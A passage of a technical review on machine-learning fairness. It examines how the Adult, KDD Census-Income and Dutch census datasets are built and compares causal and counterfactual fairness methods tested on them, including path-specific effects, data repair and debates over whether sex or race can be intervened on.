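The Dutch dataset has no income column. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, turned it into a prediction task by dividing occupations into two classes, which they called high-income and low-income professions. Le Quy and colleagues call these classes high-level (prestigious) and low-level. The outcome is the kind of job a person has, so two people in the same class could earn very different amounts.

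Žliobaitė and colleagues removed minors, people whose profession was unknown and people in several mid-level professions. This left 60,420 records, each with 11 categorical inputs: sex, age group, position in the household, household size, previous place of residence, citizenship, country of birth, education, economic status, current economic activity and marital status.

Removing mid-level jobs makes occupations easier to classify than they are in the real labour market. If men and women hold those jobs at different rates, removing them also changes the gap between men and women in the data. The dataset therefore doesn't test methods on borderline occupations, where a small bias would be most likely to change the result.

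Fairness researchers have few European alternatives. Legast and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for tabular ones with a good and a bad outcome. They found 22, of which 14 were from the United States and three were European. The Dutch census was one of two European datasets from this century. Legast and colleagues rejected it as a new benchmark because access to the original data requires approval, although Le Quy and colleagues have put their version of the extract online.

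### The raw gaps

Žliobaitė and colleagues report that 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women in Adult are high earners, although their table mislabels these percentages as annual income in thousands of dollars. With 32,650 men and 16,192 women, the overall rate would be 23.9%, which agrees with the UCI codebook. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a paper on detecting misleading database queries, also reports 30% and 11%.

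The rates for the other two datasets come from counts reported by Le Quy and colleagues. All the KDD Census-Income percentages below, except the share with missing values, are based on the 284,556 records that remained after cleaning.

| | Adult | KDD Census-Income | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 1994 | 1994 and 1995 | 2001 |
| Records | 48,842 | 299,285 | 60,420 |
| Input columns | 14 | about 40 | 11 |
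| Records with missing values | 7.4% | 52.7% | none |
| Share of women | 33.2% | 52.0% | 50.1% |
| Positive outcome | adjusted gross income over $50,000 | total personal income over $50,000 | high-level occupation |
| Positive, everyone | 23.9% | 6.1% | 47.6% |
| Positive, women | 10.9% | 2.51% | 32.7% |
| Positive, men | 30.4% | 10.03% | 62.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.5 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Men's rate divided by women's | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
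| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 76% (75% without incomplete records) | 94% | 52% |

The three datasets rank in opposite orders depending on whether the gap between men and women is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. KDD Census-Income has the smallest gap in percentage points but the largest ratio, because high incomes are rare in it for both men and women. The Dutch census has the largest gap in percentage points and the smallest ratio. Fairness papers usually report differences in percentage points, so a predictor can look nearly fair on KDD Census-Income just by making few positive predictions.

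The last row of the table helps in judging how much accuracy is lost by making a predictor fair. A predictor that always gives the more common answer is trivially counterfactually fair, and on KDD Census-Income it is right 94% of the time. A fair predictor with 94% accuracy on that dataset may therefore have learned nothing, while the same accuracy on the Dutch census would be remarkable. For Adult, the UCI codebook lists the error rates of 16 early algorithms on the complete records. The best was right about 86% of the time, 11 percentage points better than always answering "no".

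Income gaps by race are smaller, at least in KDD Census-Income, where 6.7% of white people and 3.2% of others have a high income. Le Quy and colleagues report 29,239 non-white people, which does not match their total of 284,556. Subtracting the 239,081 white people from that total leaves 45,475, or 16%, and with that share the two rates average to the overall 6.1%. In Adult, 86% of the people with complete records are white. Both datasets have five racial categories, including the outdated "Asian-Pac-Islander", but researchers typically merge all except "White" into one. Changing a white person's race in a causal model then means making them "non-white", without specifying whether they are now Black, Asian or Native American.

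### Why the two income gaps differ

Adult and KDD Census-Income use the same survey and income threshold, yet high incomes are about four times as common in Adult. One reason is that KDD Census-Income includes children. The March 1996 codebook lists about 28,000 children under 15 and 94,000 older people, so roughly 23% of the people surveyed are children. The survey does not collect data on their income, so they would all count as low earners.

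If KDD Census-Income contains the same share of children, and that share is equal among males and females, removing them would raise the high-income rate to about 13% for men and 3.3% for women. The gap would grow from 7.5 to about 10 percentage points, which is still only half the gap in Adult. The ratio between the two rates would not change, because removing the same share of low earners from both groups multiplies both rates by the same factor.

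Adult's other filters may explain some of the rest. Becker also removed adults who did no paid work, and the filters evidently removed more women than men, since women are 33% of Adult but 52% of KDD Census-Income. Removing adults without paid work would therefore raise the women's rate by more than the men's, lowering the ratio from 4.0 towards Adult's 2.8.

The remaining difference is what counts as income. IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that distributes census and survey data, defines adjusted gross income as a person's pre-tax income from taxable sources, minus items such as retirement contributions and alimony paid. The Census Bureau calculates this figure instead of asking for it in interviews. Its model simulates people's tax returns, partly from outside sources such as tax authority statistics. The outcome to be predicted in Adult is therefore partly the output of another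 model.

The same tax model produces the capital gains and losses in two of Adult's input columns. Capital gains are part of taxable income, so an arrow from capital gains to income in a causal graph of Adult largely represents addition and explains little about how a person came to earn more. A lender who wanted to predict someone's income also wouldn't usually know their capital gains without knowing their salary.

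### Couples who file together

Married couples in the United States can file one tax return for both partners. The March 1996 codebook lists a column that records this, with separate codes for joint returns. According to a note in IPUMS's *UH_AGI_A1*, which documents the survey's adjusted gross income column from 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit, so for a couple who file together it can be the income of both.

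If a husband and wife each earn $30,000 and have nothing to subtract, their joint figure is $60,000. A record with that figure counts as high income in Adult, even though neither spouse earned $50,000. Both would count as low earners in KDD Census-Income, which uses each person's own total.

*Bias in OLAP Queries* used software to look for the columns that explain why 11% of women and 30% of men in Adult have a high income. Marital status accounted for most of the difference, followed by education. Married people were much more likely to have a high income, and the data contained more married men than married women. The paper concludes that Adult is inconsistent and that nobody should use it to investigate gender discrimination. It wrongly describes the income figure as coming from people's actual tax forms, but the objection about couples also applies to simulated returns.

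A household survey should find husbands and wives in similar numbers, so Becker's filters probably removed many of the wives. Some would have had no paid work, and others may have been removed because of how the survey recorded joint tax returns. The IPUMS note doesn't make clear whether both partners' records show the couple's income or only the head's record does. If a wife's own record showed zero income, the filter that required more than $100 would have removed her from Adult however much she earned.

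This problem affects the causal models as well as the raw gap. In a model of Adult, marriage may appear to raise income partly because the outcome includes a spouse's income. A counterfactual that changes an unmarried woman into a married man would then compare her own income with a couple's. KDD Census-Income doesn't have this problem, so it is the better dataset for questions about an individual's income, even though it includes children and has few high earners.

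### Which columns could sex or race affect?

A Level 1 predictor may use only recorded columns that are not causal descendants of the protected attribute. When that attribute is sex, the predictor can use only three of Adult's 13 other input columns: age, race and native country. It cannot use working hours, which Žliobaitė and colleagues report average 36.4 a week for women in Adult and 42.4 for men.

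The survey weight is also a descendant of sex and race. According to the UCI codebook, the Census Bureau adjusts the weights until they match separate population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. A man and a woman who are otherwise identical may therefore have different weights. Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier papers in discarding the column. A modeller who kept it, thinking it was noise, would pass information about sex and race to the predictor.

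KDD Census-Income has more columns, about 40, but not many more safe ones. Sex plausibly has no effect on seven columns: age, race, Hispanic origin, country of birth, each parent's country of birth and the year of the survey. Citizenship is doubtful, because an immigrant's decision to naturalise could depend on marriage or work. In the Dutch census, age and country of birth are safe, while citizenship and previous place of residence are doubtful for similar reasons. Sex could affect the other six inputs.

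Among the safe columns, age probably contributes the most to predictions. Le Quy and colleagues find that in Adult, few people under 25 or over 60 have a high income, and that in KDD Census-Income, most high earners are over 40. But age can make a predictor look better on KDD Census-Income than it would be in practice, because the predictor can rank many low earners correctly by separating children from adults, without learning which adults earn more.

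When race is the protected attribute, sex and age are both safe columns, but the columns about birthplace are harder to judge. A person's race does not cause them to be born in Mexico or Vietnam, so native country is not a descendant of race. However, family history affects both race and native country, and the parents' countries of birth in KDD Census-Income nearly record that history. The rule for non-descendants would let a predictor use these columns, just as it would a mother's race, unless the modeller protects them too. The Dutch dataset does not record race, and its column for country of birth has only three values.

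The descendants also include some of the most useful inputs. In the Dutch data, 89.5% of people with tertiary education have a high-level occupation, while about 80% of those with only lower secondary education have a low-level one. A Level 1 predictor could not use the education column.

Some columns are also more closely related to sex than others. Žliobaitė and colleagues calculated, for one column at a time, how much of the gap between men and women would remain if that column were an acceptable explanation. In Adult, relationship and marital status explained a large part of the gap, age and working hours explained some, and race explained none. In the Dutch census, single columns explained much less, because many were only weakly related to sex.

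They then trained a decision tree on each dataset without the sex column. Its predictions still showed unexplained differences between men and women, most clearly on Adult.

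## Which effects of sex or race should count as unfair?

Žliobaitė and colleagues measured how much of the gap between men and women each column could explain if it were an acceptable explanation. Under counterfactual fairness, no such explanation is acceptable. If sex affects a person's schooling, marriage or working hours, those effects must not change the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues had in mind problems where unfair treatment produced the columns between the protected attribute and the outcome, as with the borrower who defaults after a prejudiced employer refuses to hire them. The same could be true of census columns. A woman may work 35 hours because she prefers to, because she cannot find childcare, or because her employer offers overtime to men first. The record contains only the number 35, so a predictor cannot separate the effect of her preference from the effects of the other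 causes. Forbidding every effect of sex makes that separation unnecessary.

Counterfactual fairness also forbids effects that many people would accept. At Berkeley in the 1970s, women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants, so the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) judge that an effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues agree if the applicant controlled the choice, and they suggest a version of their definition that permits this effect.

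People disagree about that proviso. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) imagine a bank whose loan decisions depend on race, postcode and income. They count race's effect through postcode as discrimination, because segregated housing lets a postcode stand in for race. They accept its effect through income, because a bank may reasonably refuse a loan to someone who earns little. Yet they describe the income difference as some groups being underpaid, which the stricter view treats as a reason to forbid that effect too.

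To permit a route, Kusner and colleagues change the protected attribute but keep the recorded value of every column that is not on an unfair route. In the example of the woman who works 40 hours, the lender scores people by 0.02 × hours − 0.5. If hours are an acceptable explanation, her counterfactual also works 40 hours, both score 0.30, and the lender passes. If the only unfair route is the direct arrow from sex to the prediction, every other column keeps its recorded value and the test becomes an attribute flip. Someone who uses the flip therefore accepts every indirect effect of sex, perhaps without meaning to.

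### The path-specific effect

A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that travels along chosen routes in the causal graph. Let π be the set of chosen routes from sex, A, to the outcome, Y. The effect along π of changing women to men is

PSE(π) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1 along π, A = 0 elsewhere)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

The first term describes people whose sex is set to male along the routes in π and to female along all other routes. We can judge a predictor instead of the recorded outcome by replacing Y with Ŷ.

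Suppose that sex affects income directly and through marriage, with these invented rates.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 20% | 60% |
| High income, if single | 5% | 10% |
| High income, if married | 30% | 40% |

Overall, 10% of the women and 28% of the men have a high income, so the total effect is 18 points. For the direct effect, give women the men's income rates but leave their marriages alone:

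Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) P(m | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%) − 10% = 6 points

For the effect through marriage, give them the men's marriage rate but keep the women's income rates:

Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m) P(m | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%) − 10% = 10 points

The two parts add up to 16 points instead of 18 because marriage raises the rate by 25 points for women and 30 for men, and neither calculation counts the extra 5 points for the additional 40% who marry. Zhang and colleagues warn that direct and indirect effects need not sum to the effect along both routes.

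In a larger graph, the probabilities for each variable that sex affects directly are calculated using the value for men if the arrow from sex to that variable begins a route in π, and the value for women otherwise. All other variables keep their usual probabilities given their direct causes.

These formulas require that the data include every common cause of the variables. Suppose poor health makes people less likely to marry and to earn a high income. If the data omit health, comparing married with single people mixes the effect of marriage with that of health. Even the direct effect of sex then can't be estimated correctly, because its formula also compares men and women with the same marital status.

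### When the data cannot separate the routes

Some path-specific effects remain unknown even if the graph is right and nothing is missing from it. Consider this graph:

```
Sex ──→ Marital status ──→ Hours ──→ Income
               │                        ↑
               └────────────────────────┘
```

Suppose we want to measure only the effect of sex on income that passes through marital status and then hours worked. We would have to determine a woman's hours using the marital status she would have had as a man, while determining the direct effect of marital status on her income using the one she has as a woman. If the two differ, we would be treating her as married in one step and single in the other. Marital status is called a "recanting witness" because it would need two conflicting values, like the testimony of a witness who takes back an earlier statement.

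A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen route passes through it and another route from it to the outcome is not part of any chosen route. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that observational data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if the graph contains no recanting witness.

Suppose half of women and half of men are married, 80% of married people and 20% of single people work long hours, and only married people who work long hours have a high income. In one model, changing a person's sex would never change their marital status. In another, it always would. Both models produce the same data, with 40% of women and 40% of men on a high income, but they give different values for the effect of sex on income through marital status and then working hours. In the first model, this effect is zero. In the second, married women would work the hours of single men but still count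 as married when their income is determined. Only 20% of them would then work long hours, and the share of all women with a high income would fall by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 10%. A census can't show which model is right, because it can't record what a person's marital status would have been if they were the other sex.

In Adult, whether this problem arises depends on the causal order of marital status and education. If marital status comes first, as in Nabi and Shpitser's graph, the data can determine the effect of all the routes through marital status. If education comes first, as in *IncomeSCM*, and also affects income in other ways, education is a recanting witness and the data cannot determine that effect.

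### Marital status in two censuses

Zhang and colleagues measured path-specific effects in Adult and in the Dutch census. They learned both causal graphs with the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and then deletes the link between any two that test as independent given some of the others. They set the significance threshold for these tests at 0.01.

The PC algorithm often cannot determine which way an arrow points, so the researchers sorted the columns into three tiers by time and allowed no arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. In Adult, the first tier held sex, age, race and native country, the second held education and marital status, and the third held everything else. The Dutch tiers were the same except that country of birth replaced native country and race was absent.

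The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of columns and the number of values in each column. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept 11 columns of Adult and reduced each to two values. In the Dutch data, they reduced only age to two values. Their copy of Adult had 65,123 records, a third more than the original.

One paper treated marital status as the suspect variable and counted every causal path through it as indirect discrimination. It counted an effect above 0.05 as discrimination, a threshold it attributes to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

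| | Direct effect of sex | Effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census, high-level occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

By this test Adult contains indirect but no direct discrimination against women, and the Dutch census contains direct but no indirect discrimination.

The difference is probably weak evidence about how Americans and the Dutch treated women. In the simplest graph, the effect through marriage is the difference in marriage rates multiplied by the effect of marriage on women's outcomes, 40% × 25 points in the invented example above. If men and women in a sample marry at the same rate, this product is zero however much marriage affects careers. Adult probably inflates both factors, because its filters left more married men than married women and its income figure can include a spouse's earnings. The Dutch outcome is a person's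 own occupation, which a spouse's job does not change, and most Dutch columns are only weakly related to sex.

The direct effect also includes any indirect influence of sex that does not pass through a recorded column. The Dutch data have no column for working hours or field of study. If women more often worked part-time, and part-time workers had fewer chances of a high-level job, the resulting difference would appear as a direct effect of sex. Reducing columns to two values has a similar result in Adult. A man who works 60 hours and a woman who works 45 may both fall under "long hours", and any income difference due to their hours then looks like a direct effect of sex.

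Zhang and colleagues treat the outcome as a decision, which suits a bank or an admissions office, but nobody decided that a person in Adult should earn over $50,000. The 0.175 reflects the combined effects of a labour market, a tax rule and the filters used to select the data, so it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of employers' conduct.

### Repairing the data

The repair method changes only the outcome. It adjusts the probability of a high income for each combination of income's direct causes so that every direct and indirect effect, in either direction, is at most 0.05. Of the adjustments that meet this limit, it picks the one that keeps the overall distribution of the data closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. It then generates new records from the adjusted probabilities. If there is a recanting witness, the method first deletes the arrow to the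 outcome from every column that the witness affects through marital status, then proceeds as usual.

After the repair, the direct and indirect effects were 0.013 and 0.049 in the Adult data, and 0.050 and 0.001 in the Dutch data. The values 0.049 and 0.050 are almost exactly at the limit, as expected from a method that changes the data as little as it can.

The researchers then trained classifiers on repaired Adult records and measured the effects in the classifiers' predictions for other, unrepaired records. They compared their method with three older ones: an algorithm that alters the input columns so they no longer reveal sex, and two by Žliobaitė and colleagues that relabel or resample the training records. These results are for decision trees, and a second type of classifier gave almost the same figures.

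| Method | Direct, training data | Through marriage, training data | Direct, predictions | Through marriage, predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 80.6% |
| Altered inputs | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.168 | 81.4% |
| Relabelling | −0.142 | 0.288 | −0.124 | 0.271 | 76.8% |
| Resampling | −0.142 | 0.174 | −0.051 | 0.192 | 76.6% |

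Only the first method kept both effects in the predictions under 0.05. Altering the inputs removed the effect from the training data, but it reappeared in the predictions, possibly because the classifier was trained on altered columns and then applied to unaltered ones. Relabelling and resampling gave women a direct advantage that partly offset the disadvantage through marriage. Methods that aim to reduce the overall gap can do this because that gap combines direct and indirect effects.

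Zhang and colleagues measured the effects with the kind of graph that their repair relies on, so the test favours their method if the graph is wrong. They also report no accuracy for a classifier trained on unrepaired data, so it is unclear how much accuracy the repair lost. Always predicting a low income is correct for about 76% of the records in Adult. The repaired classifier was between 4 and 5 percentage points more accurate than that, while the two methods by Žliobaitė and colleagues had almost no advantage over it.

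### Correcting a prediction

Chiappa and Gillam correct each new record as the predictor uses it and leave the training data unchanged. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair routes only.

The correction is the three-step counterfactual method, applied to some arrows and not others. Suppose that a lender's model has these invented equations, with sex again 0 for a woman and 1 for a man:

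Years married = 4 + 3 × sex + noise

Hours = 34 + 5 × sex + 0.5 × years married + noise

Score = 0.01 × hours + 0.02 × years married + 0.05 × sex

A woman who has been married for 6 years and works 40 hours has a noise term of 2 in the equation for marriage and 3 in the equation for hours. Her score is 0.52. Suppose the lender considers the direct effect of sex on the score and all effects through marriage unfair, but accepts the direct effect of sex on hours. Her corrected record then has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 years of marriage. The equation for hours keeps her actual sex but uses the corrected years of marriage, which gives 34 + 0 + 4.5 + 3 = 41.5 hours. With sex set to male in the equation for the score, she scores 0.415 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.645.

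| Routes that count as unfair | Her corrected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Direct arrow only | 0.57 |
| Direct arrow and routes through marriage | 0.645 |
| All | 0.695 |

If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, she gets the loan in the last two rows but not in the first two. Her record and the equations are the same in every row.

For the Adult dataset, Chiappa and Gillam assumed a causal graph instead of learning one. Sex, age and nationality come first, followed by marital status, then education, then type of employer, occupation and weekly hours as a group, and finally income. The graph is Nabi and Shpitser's with noise variables added. Chiappa and Gillam treat the direct arrow from sex to income and every path from sex through marital status as unfair. They treat the effects of sex on education and work that do not pass through marital status as fair.

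Real relationships are rarely linear, so they used neural networks for the equations and inferred a distribution for each person's noise. For each new record, they drew 500 noise values, corrected the record with each one, and averaged the predictions.

The noise can carry information about sex. If marriage depends on sex and age in a way that the equation omits, the inferred noise absorbs the omitted part and differs between men and women. A correction that keeps the noise would also keep this difference. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalised the model during training for any difference between the noise distributions of the two sexes. Kusner and colleagues had criticised a similar penalty in earlier work as neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, because the model first needs to be justified by a causal mechanism. The penalty can remove the difference in noise, which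 is a sign that the model is wrong, but the model may still be wrong afterwards.

They trained on 32,561 people, tested on 16,281, and switched the penalty on after 5,000 training steps. The last column gives the difference between men and women in the noise for marital status, multiplied by 10,000.

| Training steps | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Difference in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
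| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

The first row shows the smallest loss of accuracy, but its correction cannot be trusted because the noise still differs greatly between men and women. In the two middle rows, the correction lowers accuracy by 2.6 and 3.3 points, roughly 40% to 50% of the model's lead over always predicting a low income. By 20,000 steps, the corrected predictor was no more accurate than that baseline. When the researchers corrected only women's records, accuracy was 80.05%, 80.87% and 76.44% in the last three rows.

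Nabi and Shpitser's method, which averages over marital status, education and work instead of correcting them, reached 72% on the same task, compared with 82% without a fairness constraint. Correction seems to keep more information. It is harder to tell how fair it is, because Chiappa and Gillam do not report the path-specific effect that remains in their Adult predictions.

They came closer to a real check with the Berkeley data, to which they added direct discrimination against women. A predictor that used both sex and department was right 71.6% of the time, and one that used only department was right 67.9% of the time. Their corrected predictor was right 67.1% of the time, close to what it should score if it ignored the added discrimination.

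### Choosing the arrows

The choice of columns can change the result as much as the choice of method. Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, predicted income in Adult with a logistic regression and assumed that sex affects income indirectly only through years of education and occupation. Women's predicted rate of high income was 20.3 percentage points lower than men's. Of this gap, 16.5 points counted as direct and 3.9 as indirect, almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found in the recorded incomes.

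| Adult | Direct | Indirect | Columns on the indirect routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.175 | marital status, and columns it affects |
| Mahajan | 0.165 | 0.039 | education, occupation |

Mahajan's intermediate columns don't include marital status, so any effect of sex through marriage is counted as part of the direct effect. Mahajan interprets the direct effect as that of "simply having the social identity of a woman", and advises that a model of Adult must eliminate at least those 16.5 points. Someone who relied on the other graph would leave the direct effect alone and address the effect through marriage.

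*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) makes the same point with two imagined observers who hold different causal models. The first observer's model has a direct arrow from gender to the outcome, and the second's does not. The paper reports a counterfactual gender gap in decisions of −0.150 for the first observer and +0.037 for the second at the same decision threshold. It describes preferring the second model as a normative judgment, which cannot be derived from the measurements.

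Someone therefore has to decide which causal routes are admissible, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness lets institutions do so. This discretion is useful when the institution knows its field, as a university may know why people choose departments. But it is risky when the institution is the one under scrutiny, because a bank could pass by declaring income, occupation and postcode all acceptable. Forbidding every effect of sex or race removes that discretion but also rules out some explanations that nearly everyone would accept.

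### Can anyone's sex or race be changed?

All these calculations change a person's sex and keep something else about the person the same. Some statisticians have long objected to this, arguing that there is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person a race or a sex the way a researcher assigns a drug, so on this view neither has a causal effect.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object instead to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. They do not object that the experiment is impossible in practice.

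Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. A causal graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the resurrection. If each arrow is a separate mechanism, one could replace Mass with Saturday temple services for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is confused, because the Mass and the beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

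They argue that sex is like this too. More men than women apply to maths departments, and people associate maths with men. On their account, such patterns are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, so they are not effects of a separate thing called sex. Asking how a university would treat women if as many women as men applied for maths is therefore asking about a society in which sex means something else, and the answer may not tell us whether the university discriminates in ours.

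They argue for this view from what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. It would become wrong in that way if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths and into certain careers. So the supposed indirect effects make the direct effect objectionable, and one can't study the direct effect without them.

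If this is right, it is a bigger problem for path-specific fairness than for the original definition. Dividing Adult's income gap into a direct effect of sex and an effect through marriage requires a boundary between sex and marriage. The original definition forbids every effect of sex, so it can be applied without separating them. But it still needs equations that stay the same when sex changes, so the objection applies to it too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a social category. They acknowledge that deciding which practices are fair would still require a moral theory.

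Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what race would have to be for a model to change it. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that a model can change one person's race apart from that history. A biological trait would be easy to change, but they reject that account of race as scientifically outdated. They do not rule out counterfactuals, but they ask modellers to state which account of race they rely on, whom they consulted about it, what the variable leaves out, and whether the choice could do harm.

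Kusner and colleagues answered the older objection in their original paper. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers already change the race that an employer perceives by putting different names on otherwise identical job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this answer because, they argue, there is no agreed perception of race to change.

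That criticism of the experiments seems too strong. In one well-known study, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, which is informative whether or not everyone perceives race alike. Such experiments support counterfactuals about what an employer believes at one moment, when the applicant's schooling is already over. They offer little evidence about the counterfactuals for the Adult census data, which also change schooling, marriage and hours worked, and so involve a different life from birth or early childhood.

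Other researchers have tried to specify more precisely what changes when we imagine a person with a different sex or race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews several proposals. One describes race as a "bundle of sticks", whose parts could be studied separately. Another replaces questions about race with questions about things policy could change, such as education or socioeconomic status. This second proposal makes the intervention clear but answers a different question. A lender who knows what would happen if women worked the same hours as men still doesn't know what a woman's record would have been had she been a man.

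*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that race is partly made up of social facts but argues that it can still be a cause. The paper compares race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, and also because it is crimson. Changing the object from red to blue would also change its shade, but red is still a cause of the pecking. "Red" and "crimson" do not belong in the same causal graph, because neither produces the other. The paper likewise places race in a higher-level model, where changing it means changing some of the lower-level facts that make it up.

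This works neatly only if the result is the same whichever of those facts change. For the bird, changing crimson to turquoise has the same result as changing scarlet to cyan. In census data, turning a "woman" into a "man" by changing her occupation would probably affect her income differently from changing her hours. Mossé and colleagues allow the results to agree only approximately, and they say that someone must still judge which facts make up race and which comparisons matter. Their framework makes that judgement explicit, so people can dispute it.

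The dispute is now about whether the comparison should hold other things equal at all. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) considers a "thick" conception of race, which includes both formal membership in a racial category and the other attributes that tend to go with it. Comparing a Black and a white applicant with the same schooling and neighbourhood leaves out part of race on this conception, but isolates race on a thinner one.

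In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich avoid changing race or sex altogether. Loftus also co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness. They point out that US census data record birthplace, race and ethnicity, which people often define in terms of one another, so changing one without the others makes little sense. They instead use backtracking counterfactuals, in which they keep a person's race or sex and every equation the same and ask what different starting conditions, meaning different values of the noise, would have led to a different decision.

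Suppose a firm hires every majority applicant but only those minority applicants with above-average qualifications. Bynum and colleagues compare the opportunities open to each applicant and the effort each would need to get the opposite outcome. They can show that the firm is unfair without asking who a minority applicant would have been as a member of the majority.

The method still needs a causal model, and the modeller must say which characteristics a person can change. If a woman in Adult works 35 hours a week because she has no childcare, for example, the modeller must decide whether she had the opportunity to work longer hours.

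## How are predictors made counterfactually fair, and what happened on census data?

FairLearning, which predicts from inferred noise variables, needs a complete causal model, and researchers do not agree on one for Adult. Later methods try to work with less causal knowledge, and their inventors have tested most of them on Adult.

### Generating a counterfactual and penalising the difference

In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) ask the modeller only to sort the columns into those that sex could affect and those it could not. Their method then has two stages.

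1. A neural network called the generator reads a person's record and produces two versions of the affected columns, one for each sex. The real values replace the version for the person's actual sex. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the pair and guesses which version is real, while the generator learns to make that guess as hard as possible.
2. An ordinary predictor learns from the real records, but pays a penalty whenever its prediction would change if the generated columns replaced the recorded ones.

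The predictor minimises

prediction error + λ × average of (h(x, m) − h(x, m′))²

where h is the predictor, x the unaffected columns, m the recorded values of the affected columns, m′ the generated ones, and λ the weight on fairness.

Suppose weekly hours are the only affected column, and women average 36 and men 42. If the generator just copied people's hours, women's pairs would centre on 36 and men's on 42, so the discriminator could tell them apart. A generator that adds 6 hours for women and subtracts 6 for men succeeds, because it turns a woman who works 40 hours and a man who works 46 into the same pair, (40, 46).

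Unfortunately, a generator that turns the woman's 40 hours into 38 can also succeed. It corresponds to the alternative equation for men's hours, 42 − noise. Ma and colleagues prove that for one continuous column that always rises or always falls with its noise, these are the only two smooth solutions, one in which the counterfactual keeps a person's rank and one in which it reverses it. The proof also requires that, among people with the same unaffected columns, nothing unobserved influences both sex and the affected column.

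They therefore train ten generators and penalise the predictor for whichever one makes it look least fair. This protects against both solutions if both appear among the ten, but that is not guaranteed, because the solution each generator finds depends on its random starting point and training. With several affected columns there are infinitely many solutions, so ten generators cannot cover them all.

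Ma and colleagues also derive a limit on the remaining unfairness, measured as the average squared change in predictions under the true counterfactual. They give the limit as a constant times the generator's error, plus the penalty. Their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not obey it. For example, (3 + 4)² is 49, but 3² + 4² is 25. Larger constants correct the bound, so the predictor is still close to fair if the generated counterfactuals are accurate and the penalty is close to zero.

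A more serious problem is that the predictor is not allowed to use sex as an input. Ma and colleagues exclude it because they believe it could only make predictions less fair, but Kusner and colleagues' car insurer became fair by adding race. If hours are the only input and men work 6 hours more than otherwise identical women, a strictly fair predictor must give the same answer at 40 and 46 hours, at 46 and 52, and so on. No predictor whose output rises steadily with hours can do this. A heavy penalty therefore pushes the predictor to ignore hours, including the variation in hours that has nothing to do with sex.

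The generator did well in simulations based on law school records, where the true counterfactuals are known. Its normalised error was 0.05 in one simulation and 0.08 in another, on a scale where 1 is the distance between a person's actual values and the true counterfactual. However, the simulated columns contained very little noise, and Ma and colleagues show that the two solutions are nearly the same in that case. The results may not carry over to census data, where weekly hours vary a great deal among people who otherwise look alike.

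On Adult, Ma and colleagues protected sex and treated marital status, education, occupation, hours and type of employer as affected by it. They varied the penalty on their own predictor but ran none of the rival methods on these data because, they said, nobody can observe the true counterfactuals. Men's and women's scores had clearly different distributions without the penalty but fairly similar ones with it, and the overlap grew as the penalty's weight, λ, rose. Accuracy fell as the penalty grew, which they show as a curve without giving figures. They scored fairness with generated counterfactuals, the same kind of record that the predictor had trained against. Three of the affected columns hold categories, so the proof for continuous columns does not cover this experiment.

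### Matching positions in two distributions

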